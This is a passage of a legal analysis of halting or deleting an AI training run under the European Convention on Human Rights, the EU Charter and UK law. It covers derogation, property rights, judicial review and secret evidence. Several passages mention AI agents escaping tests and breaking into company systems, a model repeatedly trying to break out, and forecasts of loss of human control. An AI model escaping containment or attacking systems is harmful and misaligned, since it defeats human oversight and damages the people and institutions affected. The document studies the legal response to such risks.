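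The same lawyer brought many of the later claims, with similar results. In *Scheffer and Others v. Slovakia* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights rejected 21 of the 48 applications as abusive because the applicants had concealed public aid they had received, and struck out two more. It considered the other 25 on the merits but found them "manifestly ill-founded". Slovakia had amended its law in October 2020 to confirm that its public health authority could order closures even in an emergency, so the measures were lawful. The same amendment excluded compensation for measures affecting an indefinite number of people.

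Some of the gyms had to close for 130 days, longer than the halt under order B. The court still found no excessive burden, for several reasons:

- The measures applied to many kinds of business, and almost every European country had similar ones.
- The pandemic itself would have reduced the owners' income even without closures.
- Losses in one period might be offset by gains in another, so the court would not consider the closure period alone.
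- Most of the applicants had received substantial aid, and others had not applied for it.

The European Court of Human Rights followed this reasoning in *Denim Retail S.R.O. and Others v. Slovakia* (2026). Panta Rhei, a chain of 68 bookshops, put its lost profits for 2021 at €3.5 million and acknowledged receiving about €2.2 million in aid. A ski-lift operator estimated its lost income at about €178,000 and had received roughly €30,000. The court called the support substantial in both cases, although it covered only about a sixth of the ski-lift operator's estimated loss. The court also rejected Panta Rhei's complaint that newsstands and hardware shops could stay open, because the chain had not shown that its situation was comparable to theirs.

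These decisions help a state less when it halts only one AI developer. As in the national courts, the group could argue that order B singles it out without offering aid, and the state could reply that the group's own model is the danger. The group could add that it would not have suffered the loss without the order, and that rival models are easier to compare with each other than bookshops are with hardware shops.

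The developer would need to calculate its loss carefully, because in *Scheffer* the European Court of Human Rights doubted that owners could claim both their operating expenses and the revenue those expenses would have generated. If the group's €270 million consisted of €90 million for running the idle cluster and €180 million in delayed sales, the court might question the total for the same reason. The developer should also disclose any insurance payment or public support from the start.

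### The duty to protect life

Article 2 requires states to protect life by law, which can require them to act against dangerous private activities. *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) concerned a rubbish tip in Istanbul surrounded by slums where thousands of people lived. An expert report warned in May 1991 that methane could explode there, but the authorities took no effective action. An explosion in April 1993 killed 39 people, including nine of the applicant's relatives. The Strasbourg court found a violation because the authorities knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk and failed to take the necessary measures.

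A government could rely on this judgment to argue that the duty to protect life gives a halt order a particularly important aim and therefore justifies a heavier burden on the developer. It could also argue that it would itself violate the Convention if it ignored a credible warning and people died. Slovakia made a similar argument in *Scheffer*. The court agreed that protecting public health was a legitimate aim, but it based its decision on the state's wide margin of appreciation rather than on a duty to close businesses.

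If the German emergency statute does not cover AI training, the authority cannot derive the power to stop it from Article 2 of the Convention. The duty to protect life usually does not require a particular measure, and it must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on the state. In *Öneryıldız*, the court suggested that installing a gas-extraction system in time could have been effective. A developer could similarly argue that isolating the cluster would satisfy the duty without stopping the training run.

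### Disputed and unprecedented risks

What Article 2 requires is less clear if experts disagree about the danger. In *L.C.B. v. the United Kingdom* (1998), a woman with leukaemia complained that the state had not warned her parents about her father's possible exposure to radiation during nuclear tests. The court held that the state had to act only if, on the information then available, the exposure appeared likely to create a real risk to her health, and it found no violation.

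The court took a more precautionary approach in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), about an area near Naples where criminals had dumped and burned waste for decades. Nobody could establish exactly how the pollution had affected each resident, but the court held that Italy still had a duty to protect them, which included investigating the danger and assessing how serious it was.

But the general danger near Naples had been known for years, whereas a catastrophe caused by an advanced AI model would have no precedent. The state's argument is strongest if a model has already attacked hospitals or if repeated tests show that it helps people make a lethal pathogen. If the authority has only general forecasts of loss of control, *Cannavacciuolo* supports a duty to investigate, perhaps by testing the model, more than a duty to stop it. Even then, Article 1 of Protocol No. 1 may permit a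 precautionary halt that Article 2 does not require.

### Order B and a deletion order

Suppose the group has spent €200 million on its training run when the German authority acts. Under order B, it must pause for 90 days but may keep the saved copy. Under the variant, it must delete every copy.

| | Order B | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Main possession affected | The cluster | The saved model |
| Likely classification | Control of use | Deprivation or control of use, depending mainly on the developer's conduct |
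| Financial effect | €270 million in costs and delayed income | Loss of an asset that cost €200 million to create |
| Compensation under the Convention | Only a factor in the balance | Normally due if the order is a deprivation |

Order B would probably be compatible with the Convention if the statute covered AI training, the group could challenge the order promptly and the authority had credible evidence. The group's best argument would be that it alone bears the cost of protecting everyone, without aid or a fair chance to show that the run is safe. That argument would probably fail because the group can absorb the loss and resume after three months. National law may still entitle it to compensation.

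The deletion order might cost the group less, but it would be harder to defend because nobody could reverse it if the evidence proved wrong. The authority would have to explain why it could not instead seal an encrypted copy in a secure facility. It might answer that someone could steal the copy and that no later order could recover it. But if the model had already contributed to deaths, the state's duty under Article 2 to investigate them would be a reason to keep a copy as evidence.

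If the court treated deletion as a deprivation, the parties would also dispute the value of the weights. The group would start from the €200 million it had spent, while the state would argue that a model nobody may safely run has little market value. A US parent that owned the weights could also rely on the general principles of international law, which the rule on deprivation refers to and the court applies only to foreign owners.

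The group could challenge the order even if it kept other copies in the United States, where Germany had not yet tried to enforce deletion. In *The J. Paul Getty Trust and Others v. Italy* (2024), an Italian court had ordered the confiscation of an ancient statue held by the trust's museum in California. The Strasbourg court held that merely issuing the order interfered with the trust's property rights, although it found the confiscation justified.

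## Suspending Convention rights in an emergency under Article 15

Article 15 lets a state suspend some Convention duties during a grave emergency, a step called derogation. A government could use it if it doubted that its halt order would pass the ordinary property test. A derogation would add little to a 90-day halt of one training run, because the Convention already allows such a halt if the law is clear and the evidence credible. It could matter more if a government wanted to delete models without compensation or ban large training runs for years. An attack by AI agents that was already paralysing a country would probably meet the conditions for derogation, but a general forecast that AI will escape human control probably would not.

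### Conditions and limits

Article 15 allows a state to suspend Convention rights only in a war or another "public emergency threatening the life of the nation". The state may take only the measures that the emergency strictly requires, and these must be consistent with its other duties under international law. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023) explains that the state must also keep the Secretary General of the Council of Europe fully informed of its measures and the reasons for them, and report when the measures end.

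A state can never suspend the right to life (except for deaths from lawful acts of war), the bans on torture and slavery, or the rule against punishment without law. Three protocols also prevent it from suspending the bans on the death penalty and on trying someone twice for the same offence. A state can suspend the rights that a developer would most likely invoke, which are property, freedom of expression and the right to a fair hearing. But because the rule against punishment without law still applies, it could not prosecute engineers for a training run that was legal when they carried it out.

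The judges reach Article 15 only if the measure fails under the ordinary Convention rights. If order B strikes a fair balance under the property right, they don't need to decide whether Germany faced an emergency. A state can therefore file a derogation as a fallback without admitting a breach, and states usually say only that their measures "may" involve a derogation.

### What threatens the life of a nation

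In *Lawless v. Ireland (No. 3)* (1961), the European Court of Human Rights defined a public emergency as an exceptional crisis that "affects the whole population" and threatens "the organised life of the community". Ireland had detained a suspected member of the IRA without trial for five months in 1957. Irish public institutions were still working more or less normally, but the court accepted that Ireland could infer an emergency from three facts together: a secret army was operating in the country, its cross-border raids were endangering relations with the United Kingdom, and its attacks had increased alarmingly since the autumn of 1956. The French text, which is the authentic one, also requires the danger to be "imminent", according to the University of Milano-Bicocca's note on *Lawless v Ireland No 3*.

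In April 1967 Greek army officers seized power and suspended rights, claiming that Communists were about to overthrow the state. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands complained to the European Commission of Human Rights, a Council of Europe body that then examined complaints before the court did. In 1969 the Commission found that no emergency justified the suspension. It held that an emergency must be actual or imminent and threaten the organised life of the whole nation, and that the restrictions the Convention normally permits must be plainly inadequate. The court has since accepted that a crisis in one region, such as Northern Ireland, can be enough.

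*Denmark v Greece I* distinguished evidence of Communist plans from evidence that the Communists could carry them out. It called the evidence of stockpiled weapons "slight". A former chief of the general staff testified that the army could have neutralised the Communists within hours.

The European Court of Human Rights took a broader view of imminence in its 2009 decision in *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom*. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United Kingdom had derogated so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without charge. Al-Qaeda had not yet attacked Britain, and the detainees argued that an "inchoate fear" of an attack was not enough. The court held that an attack was imminent because it might come without warning at any time, and that a state need not "wait for disaster to strike". It found it striking that no other state had derogated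 over al-Qaeda, but left each government to assess the danger to its own people.

The United Kingdom still lost because the government could detain only foreigners, although British suspects posed a similar threat. The measures were therefore discriminatory and disproportionate, as the House of Lords had already held.

### A derogation the court rejected

Violence followed a disputed presidential election in Armenia in 2008. On 1 March ten people died in Yerevan, and rioters burned vehicles and looted shops. The president declared a 20-day state of emergency that night. Security officers then twice stopped the company Dareskizb from printing its opposition newspaper.

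In *Dareskizb Ltd v. Armenia* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that public order had been in serious danger, but not that the life of the nation had been. Most of the crowd had apparently stayed peaceful while small groups committed the violence, and the government had no evidence for its claim that they had firearms. Heavy-handed policing may have contributed to the escalation. Because the derogation was invalid, freedom of expression applied in full, and Armenia had breached it.

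Armenia's courts had also never examined whether the emergency was necessary. The administrative court sent Dareskizb to the Constitutional Court, which said that a company could not challenge a presidential decree there. The Strasbourg court found that this denied the company access to a court. It also contrasted this lack of scrutiny with the British case, in which national judges had examined the evidence for the emergency, including secret evidence.

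A government that halts AI development on secret evidence should show that evidence to its own judges early. If those judges accept it, the Strasbourg court will give their view significant weight. If nobody independent has seen it, the developer can rely on *Dareskizb* to argue that the state has asserted an emergency without proving it.

### The pandemic derogations

Ten of the Council of Europe's 47 member states at the time derogated because of COVID-19, according to its *Informal Chronology of Derogations Under Article 15 of the Convention* (2022).

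| States | Rights they named |
|---|---|
| Albania, Estonia, Georgia | Property, along with others such as private life, assembly and free movement |
| Latvia, Moldova, North Macedonia | Assembly, education and free movement, but not property |
| Armenia, Romania, San Marino, Serbia | None specified |

Nine of the ten states had ended their first derogations by mid-September 2020. Georgia kept extending its own, and the last extension in that list ran until January 2023.

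Most governments, including those of Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom, closed businesses without derogating. They had little need to, because the Convention already lets states restrict most rights to protect health. Agence Europe's *COVID-19, emergency measures taken do not require activation of derogation from ECHR* (2020) made this point in its headline in the first weeks of the pandemic. Later rulings supported it. Slovakia defeated the gym owners' property claims without having derogated. Romania had derogated, but in *Terheş v. Romania* (2021) the court did not need to consider the derogation to reject a complaint about the lockdown, because the applicant relied only on the right to liberty, which did not apply.

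Makszimov (2020), in *Coronavirus derogations from human rights send wrong signal, say MEPs*, reported critics' political concerns about the message that derogations sent. The legal scholar Alan Greene (2020) took the opposite view, arguing that the pandemic was close to an "ideal state of emergency" for Article 15, and that governments which did not use it risked making exceptional powers seem normal.

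### Whether an AI danger would qualify

A government acting on a forecast of loss of control would rely on *A. and Others*. Like a terrorist attack, a powerful model's escape might come without warning and be impossible to reverse. The developer would answer that al-Qaeda had killed thousands three months before the British derogation, so its intentions and abilities were not in doubt. A forecast that AI might become uncontrollable within ten years does not identify a system that could cause the disaster or give a reason to expect it soon.

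The Greek investigators' distinction between plans and ability would also help the developer. Safety tests often show that a model can do something dangerous, but not that the model or its users are about to do it. The government would need evidence of both plans and ability. Its case would be much stronger if an intermediate copy of the model had repeatedly tried to break out, and the next stage of training, due in weeks, was likely to give it the skills to succeed.

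A threat to all humanity can also threaten "the nation". The *Lawless* definition requires a danger to a country's whole population and its organised life, but doesn't require other countries to be safe. COVID-19 was a danger everywhere, and ten states still derogated over it. The global scale is more of a problem when the government has to show that its own measure is strictly required, because similar training runs may continue abroad.

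A government would have an easier case if an attack were already under way. If AI agents had disabled hospitals, electricity and payments across the country, the government would not have to prove imminence, and it could point to disruption of the nation's organised life. A smaller attack might not be enough. The agents that escaped from tests in the summer of 2026 broke into companies' systems, which was serious for those companies but did not threaten the life of any nation. A government could cite *Lawless* and argue that several escapes, growing abilities and attacks across borders together amount to an emergency. But in *Lawless* the IRA had killed people, and the Irish government could show that IRA violence was steadily increasing.

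| | Forecast of loss of control | Limited escapes, as in summer 2026 | Attack disabling essential services nationwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual or imminent? | Doubtful without evidence about a particular system | Yes, if another escape could happen at any time | Yes |
| Threat to the life of the nation? | Yes, if the forecast is right | Probably not | Yes |
| Measure easiest to justify | Testing and inspection | Limits on tests and network access | Shutting down the attacking model |

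A current attack, as in the last row, is the easiest emergency to prove, but it mainly justifies action against the attacking model. A government that wanted to stop all training would also have to explain how the unrelated runs could make the emergency worse.

### What the emergency would strictly require

The court asks whether ordinary law could have met the danger. In *Lawless*, ordinary and special courts could not cope because the IRA's secrecy and the fear it created made evidence hard to obtain. An AI authority might similarly argue that it cannot wait for a full investigation while a model spreads across other companies' servers. That argument would be weaker if the developer had already offered access to its logs and cluster.

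Safeguards matter too. The Irish parliament could end the detention powers at any time, a commission that included two judges could order a detainee's release, and the government promised to free anyone who undertook to obey the law. Lawless gave such an undertaking and went free. A halt order could similarly let the developer resume training once it had disconnected the cluster and admitted inspectors. Judging by the British case, an order that stopped only foreign developers would probably fail if domestic ones posed the same danger.

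An emergency can last for years, as it did in Northern Ireland, so Article 15 does not rule out a long ban on training. But the state must keep the need for the ban under review, and the European Court of Human Rights applies the "strictly required" test more stringently as the danger declines.

The measures must also respect the state's other international duties. The European Court of Human Rights' *Article 15* page notes that in 2024 the court ruled against Türkiye partly because its measures were inconsistent with diplomatic immunity. A foreign developer might argue that a halt fails this condition because it breaches an investment treaty or EU law. The court has usually dealt with the condition briefly, so this argument is unlikely to succeed.

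The notice is the simplest condition, but a careless government can fail it. Ireland's notice, sent 12 days after its measures took effect, was soon enough. In an early case about British measures in Cyprus, the European Commission of Human Rights considered three months too long. If order B took effect on 1 March 2027, a notice sent three months later would arrive after the 90-day halt had ended. Without an official and public notice, Article 15 does not apply. A derogation limited to part of a country does not cover measures elsewhere, so Germany's notice would have to include the place where the cluster stood.

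### What a derogation would gain

Derogating would gain the state little for order B, because the ordinary property test already favours the state. The government would also find it awkward to argue that normal restrictions were plainly inadequate if the Convention already allowed the order.

A derogation would not give the authority a power it lacks under national law. The court still checks whether emergency measures were lawful. A derogation also leaves the basic rights in the German constitution in force.

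A derogation might matter for harsher measures. For example, if the state deleted a model's weights without compensation, it could rely on a valid derogation to argue that it had to destroy every copy at once. It would still have to explain why the emergency required it to withhold payment, since it could pay the developer later. A derogation could also support measures against people, such as confining researchers to their homes or stopping them from publishing a dangerous technique.

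A government might try to suspend the right to a fair hearing to stop developers from challenging a halt in court. Estonia and Georgia both listed that right in their pandemic derogations. But in *Pişkin v. Turkey* (2020), about a man dismissed from his job after the attempted coup of 2016, the European Court of Human Rights held that a derogation could not excuse national judges who had failed to examine the applicant's arguments properly, so a halt order would remain open to judicial review.

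Greene's argument has some force for AI. A government that gives formal notice has to publish its reasons, say which measures are exceptional and announce when they end. It would also show other governments that it considers the danger extreme. But derogations since 2000 give grounds for caution. France's, after the Paris attacks of November 2015, lasted almost two years, and Türkiye's, after the attempted coup, lasted two. Wallace (2020) argues in *Derogations from the European Convention on Human Rights* that states misuse Article 15 for long-running, entrenched emergencies and that the court defers to them too much. Fear of future AI could become an emergency of this kind, since no government could easily show that the danger had passed.

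A government that briefly halts a single training run would do better to rely on the ordinary property test than to derogate under Article 15. Derogating invites a dispute over whether the life of the nation is really at risk, and the government may be able to defend its order without winning that dispute.

### Why EU law would still apply

The Charter has no equivalent of Article 15. It allows proportionate restrictions, and a grave emergency makes a severe restriction easier to justify. But a member state cannot suspend Charter rights by notifying the Council of Europe of a derogation. The official explanations of the Charter state only that the Charter does not affect member states' ability to derogate from the Convention when they act on national defence or law and order.

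A government might argue that a derogation also narrows the Charter's property right, because that right has the same meaning and scope as its Convention counterpart. The developer could reply that a derogation suspends a state's duty under the Convention without changing what the right means. The government's argument would not affect the Charter's freedom to conduct a business, which has no counterpart in the Convention.

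The EU treaties contain exceptions for public order and security, but the Court of Justice interprets them strictly. In *M.A.* (2022), Lithuania had declared an emergency because large numbers of migrants were crossing from Belarus, and its law prevented people who had entered irregularly from applying for asylum. The Court held that Lithuania could not set aside EU asylum rules by citing public order and security in general terms.

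If a German halt order carried out a Commission decision, the developer could still rely on the Charter even if Germany had derogated from the Convention. The Commission could not use Article 15 to defend order A, because only states that have joined the Convention can derogate from it.

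## Challenging a halt in the United Kingdom

If the British government stops a training run, the developer can challenge the decision in the High Court. The Human Rights Act 1998 lets companies rely on Convention rights, but the developer cannot invoke the EU Charter's freedom to conduct a business, because the Charter has not been part of UK law since Brexit. It would rely mainly on its property right and on judicial review, in which judges ask whether the minister had the power, followed a fair procedure and acted rationally. British judges give ministers wide latitude on national security, but they have struck down security measures that singled out one target without a good reason.

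### The form of the halt

The remedy for an unlawful halt depends on the halt's legal form. Judges can quash regulations or a ministerial decision that violates Convention rights, unless an Act of Parliament left the minister no choice. They cannot quash an Act, only declare it incompatible with the Convention, and it stays in force unless Parliament or the government changes it.

| Form of the halt | Could it stop a training run? | What the developer could win |
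|---|---|---|
| Emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Yes, in a serious emergency | A quashing order |
| A new Act of Parliament | Yes | A declaration of incompatibility |
| An order under the National Security and Investment Act 2021 | Only in connection with an acquisition | A quashing order |
| A direction under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, once in force | Possibly, to prevent cyberattacks | A quashing order |

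The Civil Contingencies Act contains the widest existing power. Emergency regulations can do almost anything that an Act of Parliament can, including destroying property without compensation. The government must satisfy several conditions:

- An emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur. It must threaten serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or consist of war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life and disruption of energy supplies, communications or health services.
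- The regulations are urgently needed to prevent, control or mitigate the emergency.
- Existing legislation might not be effective enough, or relying on it would risk serious delay.
- Each provision is appropriate and in due proportion to the part of the emergency it addresses.

The King makes the regulations on ministers' advice, or a senior minister does if that would cause serious delay. They lapse after 30 days at most, and sooner unless both Houses of Parliament approve them within seven days of receiving them. The government can then make new ones, so a 90-day halt would need three sets. The Act treats emergency regulations as subordinate legislation for the purposes of the Human Rights Act, even if they amend an Act of Parliament, so a court can quash them. The regulations cannot amend the Human Rights Act.

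The government relied on public health law instead of this power during the pandemic, and judges have rarely interpreted its conditions. As under Article 15 of the Convention, an attack that was already shutting down hospitals would qualify as an emergency, but a long-range forecast of losing control of AI would not, because the loss of control would not be "about to occur".

A government with a secure majority could avoid these conditions by passing a new Act. Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act 2020 within a week. If an Act banned large training runs, the developer could win its human rights case and still have to obey the ban. A judge could not suspend the Act on human rights grounds, even temporarily. The developer could then only complain to the Strasbourg court.

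The National Security and Investment Act lets a minister block, undo or impose conditions on acquisitions of companies and assets, including software and algorithms. The minister must be satisfied, on the balance of probabilities, that an acquisition has happened or is planned and creates a risk to national security. The minister must also reasonably consider the order necessary and proportionate. This power cannot stop a developer from training a model on a cluster it has always owned. If the developer had recently bought the cluster from another company, the minister could restrict its use while reviewing the purchase. A company normally has 28 days to seek judicial review of such an order, instead of the general requirement to apply promptly and within three months.

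### New powers in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would add a power that may extend to AI training. Under clause 43 of the text introduced in November 2025, a minister could direct a "regulated person" to do, or not to do, a particular thing if a breach or disruption of an important computer system, or the threat of one, puts national security at risk. The minister must also consider the direction necessary and proportionate.

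A training cluster could fall within this power because the Bill brings data centres into the regime. Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* puts the threshold at 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts for a data centre that only its owner uses. Ten thousand modern AI chips need more than 10 megawatts, so a frontier developer's own cluster would qualify.

Whether the clause applies also depends on the type of danger. If the government expects a model to escape and break into hospital networks, it can point to a threatened breach. If it fears that the model will explain how to make a pathogen, the clause doesn't apply, because no computer system is under threat. The developer could also argue that the power exists to defend networks against intruders. The UK government's *Power to direct regulated entities* gives the example of a hostile state hiding in the systems of an essential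 service, but the clause is worded much more broadly.

The minister would normally have to consult the company and give reasons, but could skip both steps on national security grounds and forbid the company to reveal that the direction exists. The maximum penalty for disobeying would be 10% of turnover or £17 million, whichever is higher. For the group in the worked example, 10% of turnover would be €2 billion. However, the UK government intends to presume that only the turnover of the entity that received the direction counts. If the group's English subsidiary had a turnover of £100 million a year, the maximum would be £17 million, far less than the €270 million cost of a 90-day halt, although daily penalties could be added. The company can challenge a direction by judicial review.

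The Bill was not yet law when the government decided to extend it to AI. The Commons passed it on 16 June 2026, according to UK Parliament's record of its stages. On 12 October, the AI minister told Parliament that the government was considering how the Bill could better protect against AI cyberattacks and loss of control, for example through reporting of near misses (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The government tabled an amendment on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow.

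Smith (2026) is more critical in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece published as the Bill reached its last main stage for amendments. Smith objects that Parliament had little time to examine a clause that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models. The developer of a model used by an energy company or data centre could count as a "critical supplier". Inspection and testing are not a halt, but the November 2025 text treats critical suppliers as regulated persons, so a minister could then send a foreign developer a direction under clause 43, even about conduct outside the UK. After the Bill becomes law, the direction power will need secondary legislation to bring it into force.

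Some members of Parliament wanted an explicit shutdown power. *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026) proposed letting a minister shut down data centres or AI systems in a catastrophic emergency. If officials closed premises or switched off systems because an operator had broken the rules, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel or vary the officials' requirements, or to order compensation. These remedies go further than ordinary judicial review. The proposal covered only emergencies caused by a system already available to many people in the UK or to essential services, so it would not have applied to an unreleased model in training.

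In September 2026, peers also called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*). The government refused, arguing that blocking a model in Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC report relayed by Slashdot (2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*). More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but the government called that the wrong approach too (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). A developer challenging a halt in court could cite the government's own argument about models available elsewhere.

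### The four-stage test

The Supreme Court set out the modern proportionality test in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No. 2)* (2013). In October 2009 the Treasury had barred Britain's financial sector from dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, in order to hinder Iran's nuclear weapons programme. The judges considered four questions:

1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right?
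2. Is the measure rationally connected to that aim?
3. Could the government have used a less intrusive measure without unacceptably compromising the aim?
4. Does the measure strike a fair balance between the rights of the person affected and the interests of the community?

The bank won by five votes to four. The majority accepted that preventing nuclear proliferation was important, but held that the Treasury had not justified singling out Bank Mellat, because other Iranian banks might also unknowingly help to finance weapons. By six votes to three, the court also held that the Treasury should have given the bank notice and a chance to respond before acting.

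This is probably the most useful British precedent for a developer that is the only one halted. The developer would need to show that rival models have the same dangerous abilities and that the government took no action against them. A proposal to continue the run in isolation also carries more weight at the third stage than under the Strasbourg property test, which lets a state keep its chosen measure even if a milder one existed. But the isolation must protect the public about as well as the halt would.

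### Why judges defer on security

Judges apply this test themselves, but they give weight to a minister's assessment of danger. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v Rehman* (2001), the government wanted to deport a Pakistani cleric whom it suspected of supporting Islamist militants abroad. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the government did not have to prove each past act to the usual standard and could rely on an overall judgment about future risk. Lord Hoffmann said judges should defer to ministers because ministers have access to special information and expertise, and because they answer to voters if they are wrong. He still expected judges to check that the assessment had a factual basis and that a reasonable minister could have reached it.

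The Supreme Court took the same approach in *Begum* (2021). Shamima Begum left London for Syria at 15 to join Islamic State, and the Home Secretary later removed her British citizenship. The Court of Appeal ruled that she must be allowed to return to take part in her appeal. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling because the Court of Appeal had substituted its own view of the security risk for the Home Secretary's without evidence to support it.

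Both of Lord Hoffmann's reasons would help the government defend an AI halt. Narayan says that the UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists and tests the most powerful models before release. Its findings would support a minister's decision much better than a general fear of AI would. Deferring to the government's expertise is harder to justify when the dispute concerns how the developer's own cluster works, because a judge has no particular reason to believe that an official knows better than an independent engineer whether, for example, the cluster's network cables are disconnected.

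The Belmarsh case, *A v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), shows that a court can accept that an emergency exists and still reject the measure taken in response. The case concerned the detention of foreign terrorism suspects, and the dispute later reached Strasbourg. Eight of the nine judges declined to overturn the government's view that an emergency existed, since predicting an attack is largely a political judgment. Only Lord Hoffmann thought that terrorism did not threaten the life of the nation. The court nevertheless ruled against the detention by eight votes to one.

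The judges condemned the discrimination against foreigners, as the Strasbourg court later did, and also pointed out that the suspects could leave prison if they found another country to go to. That was hard to reconcile with the claim that they were too dangerous to release. A halt that stopped a training run in England but let the developer copy the model and resume it abroad would be similarly inconsistent.

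The ruling also shows why the legal form of a halt matters. The judges quashed the derogation order, which was subordinate legislation. The detention power was in an Act, so they could only declare it incompatible with the Convention. Most of the detainees stayed in custody until Parliament replaced the power about three months later.

### Lockdown, broadband and sanctions

Challengers have found it hard to repeat the success of Belmarsh or Bank Mellat in recent cases about business closures, forced sales and asset freezes.

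In *Dolan* (2020), a businessman challenged the regulations that put England into lockdown in March 2020. He argued that the public health statute did not allow restrictions on the whole population and that the lockdown violated several Convention rights. The Court of Appeal ruled that the statute did give ministers this power, because Parliament had amended it in 2008 to deal with serious epidemics. It refused to hear the human rights arguments in full because the original regulations were no longer in force and the judges found the arguments too weak. Ministers had to balance public health against economic and social harm while the science was uncertain, and they had to review the restrictions at least every 21 days.

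A developer would have a stronger argument than Dolan did that the government lacked the legal power to order the halt, since no existing statute was written for dangerous AI training. But *Dolan* also shows the risk of delay, because judges may decline to decide whether a halt was lawful if it has ended by the time they hear the case.

*L1T FM Holdings* (2024) is a closer parallel to a halt on AI development because the order affected one company. LetterOne, an investment group founded by Russian businessmen, had bought Upp, a broadband company in the east of England, in January 2021. In December 2022 the government ordered it to sell Upp, citing who ultimately owned LetterOne and the security of Upp's growing fibre network. LetterOne argued that milder safeguards would have been enough, that the forced sale violated its property rights and that the procedure had been unfair.

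The High Court rejected LetterOne's challenge in November 2024. It gave great weight to the government's prediction that Russia might exploit the network and accepted that the alternatives would not have removed the risk. The government did not have to wait for evidence that anyone had misused the network. A minister could use the same reasoning to reject a developer's promise to isolate its model. But the alternatives depended on how LetterOne's owners would behave in future, while an inspector can check today whether a cluster has an outside connection. The judgment does not bind the Court of Appeal or the Supreme Court.

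The Supreme Court was just as deferential in *Shvidler* [2025] UKSC 30. In March 2022 the government froze the assets of Eugene Shvidler, a British businessman born in the Soviet Union, because of his links with the oligarch Roman Abramovich and his former role as a director of Evraz, a steel and mining company with operations in Russia. Shvidler argued that he had no influence over the Russian government and that freezing his assets could not help to end the war in Ukraine.

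The court upheld the freeze by four votes to one. The majority thought sanctions work through their combined effect, so the government did not have to show that freezing one man's assets would change Russian policy. It also stressed ministers' expertise in foreign affairs and their responsibility to Parliament. Lord Leggatt dissented. He found no adequate evidence that freezing Shvidler's assets would advance the government's aim, and thought judges should not accept such a severe restriction of a citizen's liberty on ministers' assurance.

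The majority's reasoning would help the government answer the objection that rivals abroad will continue training. One halt could contribute to a wider effort even if it achieved little alone. The government would need to show that this effort existed, for example through an agreement with other countries to pause similar runs. If it halted a single company with no further plan, Lord Leggatt's demand for evidence of a real link would be harder to dismiss. Judges also have some reason to look more closely at AI safety decisions than at foreign policy, because AI safety depends more on testable facts.

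### Evidence the developer cannot see

The government may want to keep its strongest evidence secret. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the High Court can hold closed hearings that exclude the developer and its lawyers. The court must first find that disclosure would damage national security and that a closed procedure serves the fair and effective administration of justice. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, then represents the developer's interests. After seeing the secret evidence, the special advocate cannot discuss the case with the developer without the court's permission.

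The developer should therefore brief the special advocate before the advocate receives the secret evidence. A lawyer may not notice if officials tested an old version of the model, switched off its filters or reported one success out of 1,000 attempts. A written list of questions on these points from the developer's engineers would make the closed hearing more useful.

How much the government must tell the developer is uncertain. In *AF (No. 3)* (2009), the House of Lords held that people under control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects' movements, must know enough about the allegations to instruct their advocates effectively. But in *Tariq* (2011), the Supreme Court did not require this for an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance and was suing for discrimination. A company seeking to restart a training run faces no loss of personal liberty, so a court might allow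 the government to reveal less than *AF (No. 3)* required.

The developer can cite Bank Mellat's litigation to oppose a closed hearing. The Supreme Court reluctantly held its first closed session in that case, then found that the secret material made no difference to the result.

### Restarting before judgment

English courts can grant injunctions against ministers. The House of Lords confirmed this in *M v Home Office* (1993), after the Home Secretary had ignored a judge's order to bring an asylum seeker back to Britain. If a developer seeks an interim injunction against a halt, the judge first asks whether the developer has a serious case, then which interim order carries the lower risk of injustice.

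English law does not normally award damages just because a minister acted unlawfully, and a judge can treat an irrecoverable loss as a reason for interim relief. This gives the developer an advantage that it lacks in Luxembourg. But judges also give considerable weight to the public interest in enforcing a measure that appears lawful. In *Factortame (No. 2)* (1990), the House of Lords said that a court should not normally stop an authority from enforcing an apparently valid law unless the challenge looks firmly based.

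In May 2020 the High Court refused to let a Bradford mosque reopen for Friday prayers while its challenge to the lockdown rules was pending, although the mosque had proposed precautions. A few weeks earlier, Germany's Constitutional Court had granted a Muslim association partial relief in a similar case. An English judge would probably be at least as cautious about letting a developer restart a model that officials consider dangerous.

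An urgent full hearing may be more realistic than an injunction. In *Miller (No. 2)* in 2019, the Supreme Court ruled on the suspension of Parliament 27 days after the government announced it. If the developer's case moved as quickly, the halt would have cost €81 million by the final judgment.

### Order B in England

Suppose the group's cluster is in England and the government stops the training run on 1 March 2027 with emergency regulations. The AI Security Institute has found that an intermediate copy of the model can break into simulated electricity networks, and the next stage of training is due within weeks. The government renews the regulations twice, so the halt lasts 90 days. The US parent can sue in its own name.

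| Stage | Likely result | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to bring the case | Granted | Delay until after the halt has ended |
| Legal basis | Uncertain | Proof that an attack was, or was not, about to occur |
| Injunction | Refused | A clear legal defect, or an inspected and isolated cluster |
| Closed hearing | Allowed for some test details | A summary that lets the group answer the findings |
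| Proportionality of the first 30 days | Government wins | Evidence that it spared equally dangerous rivals |
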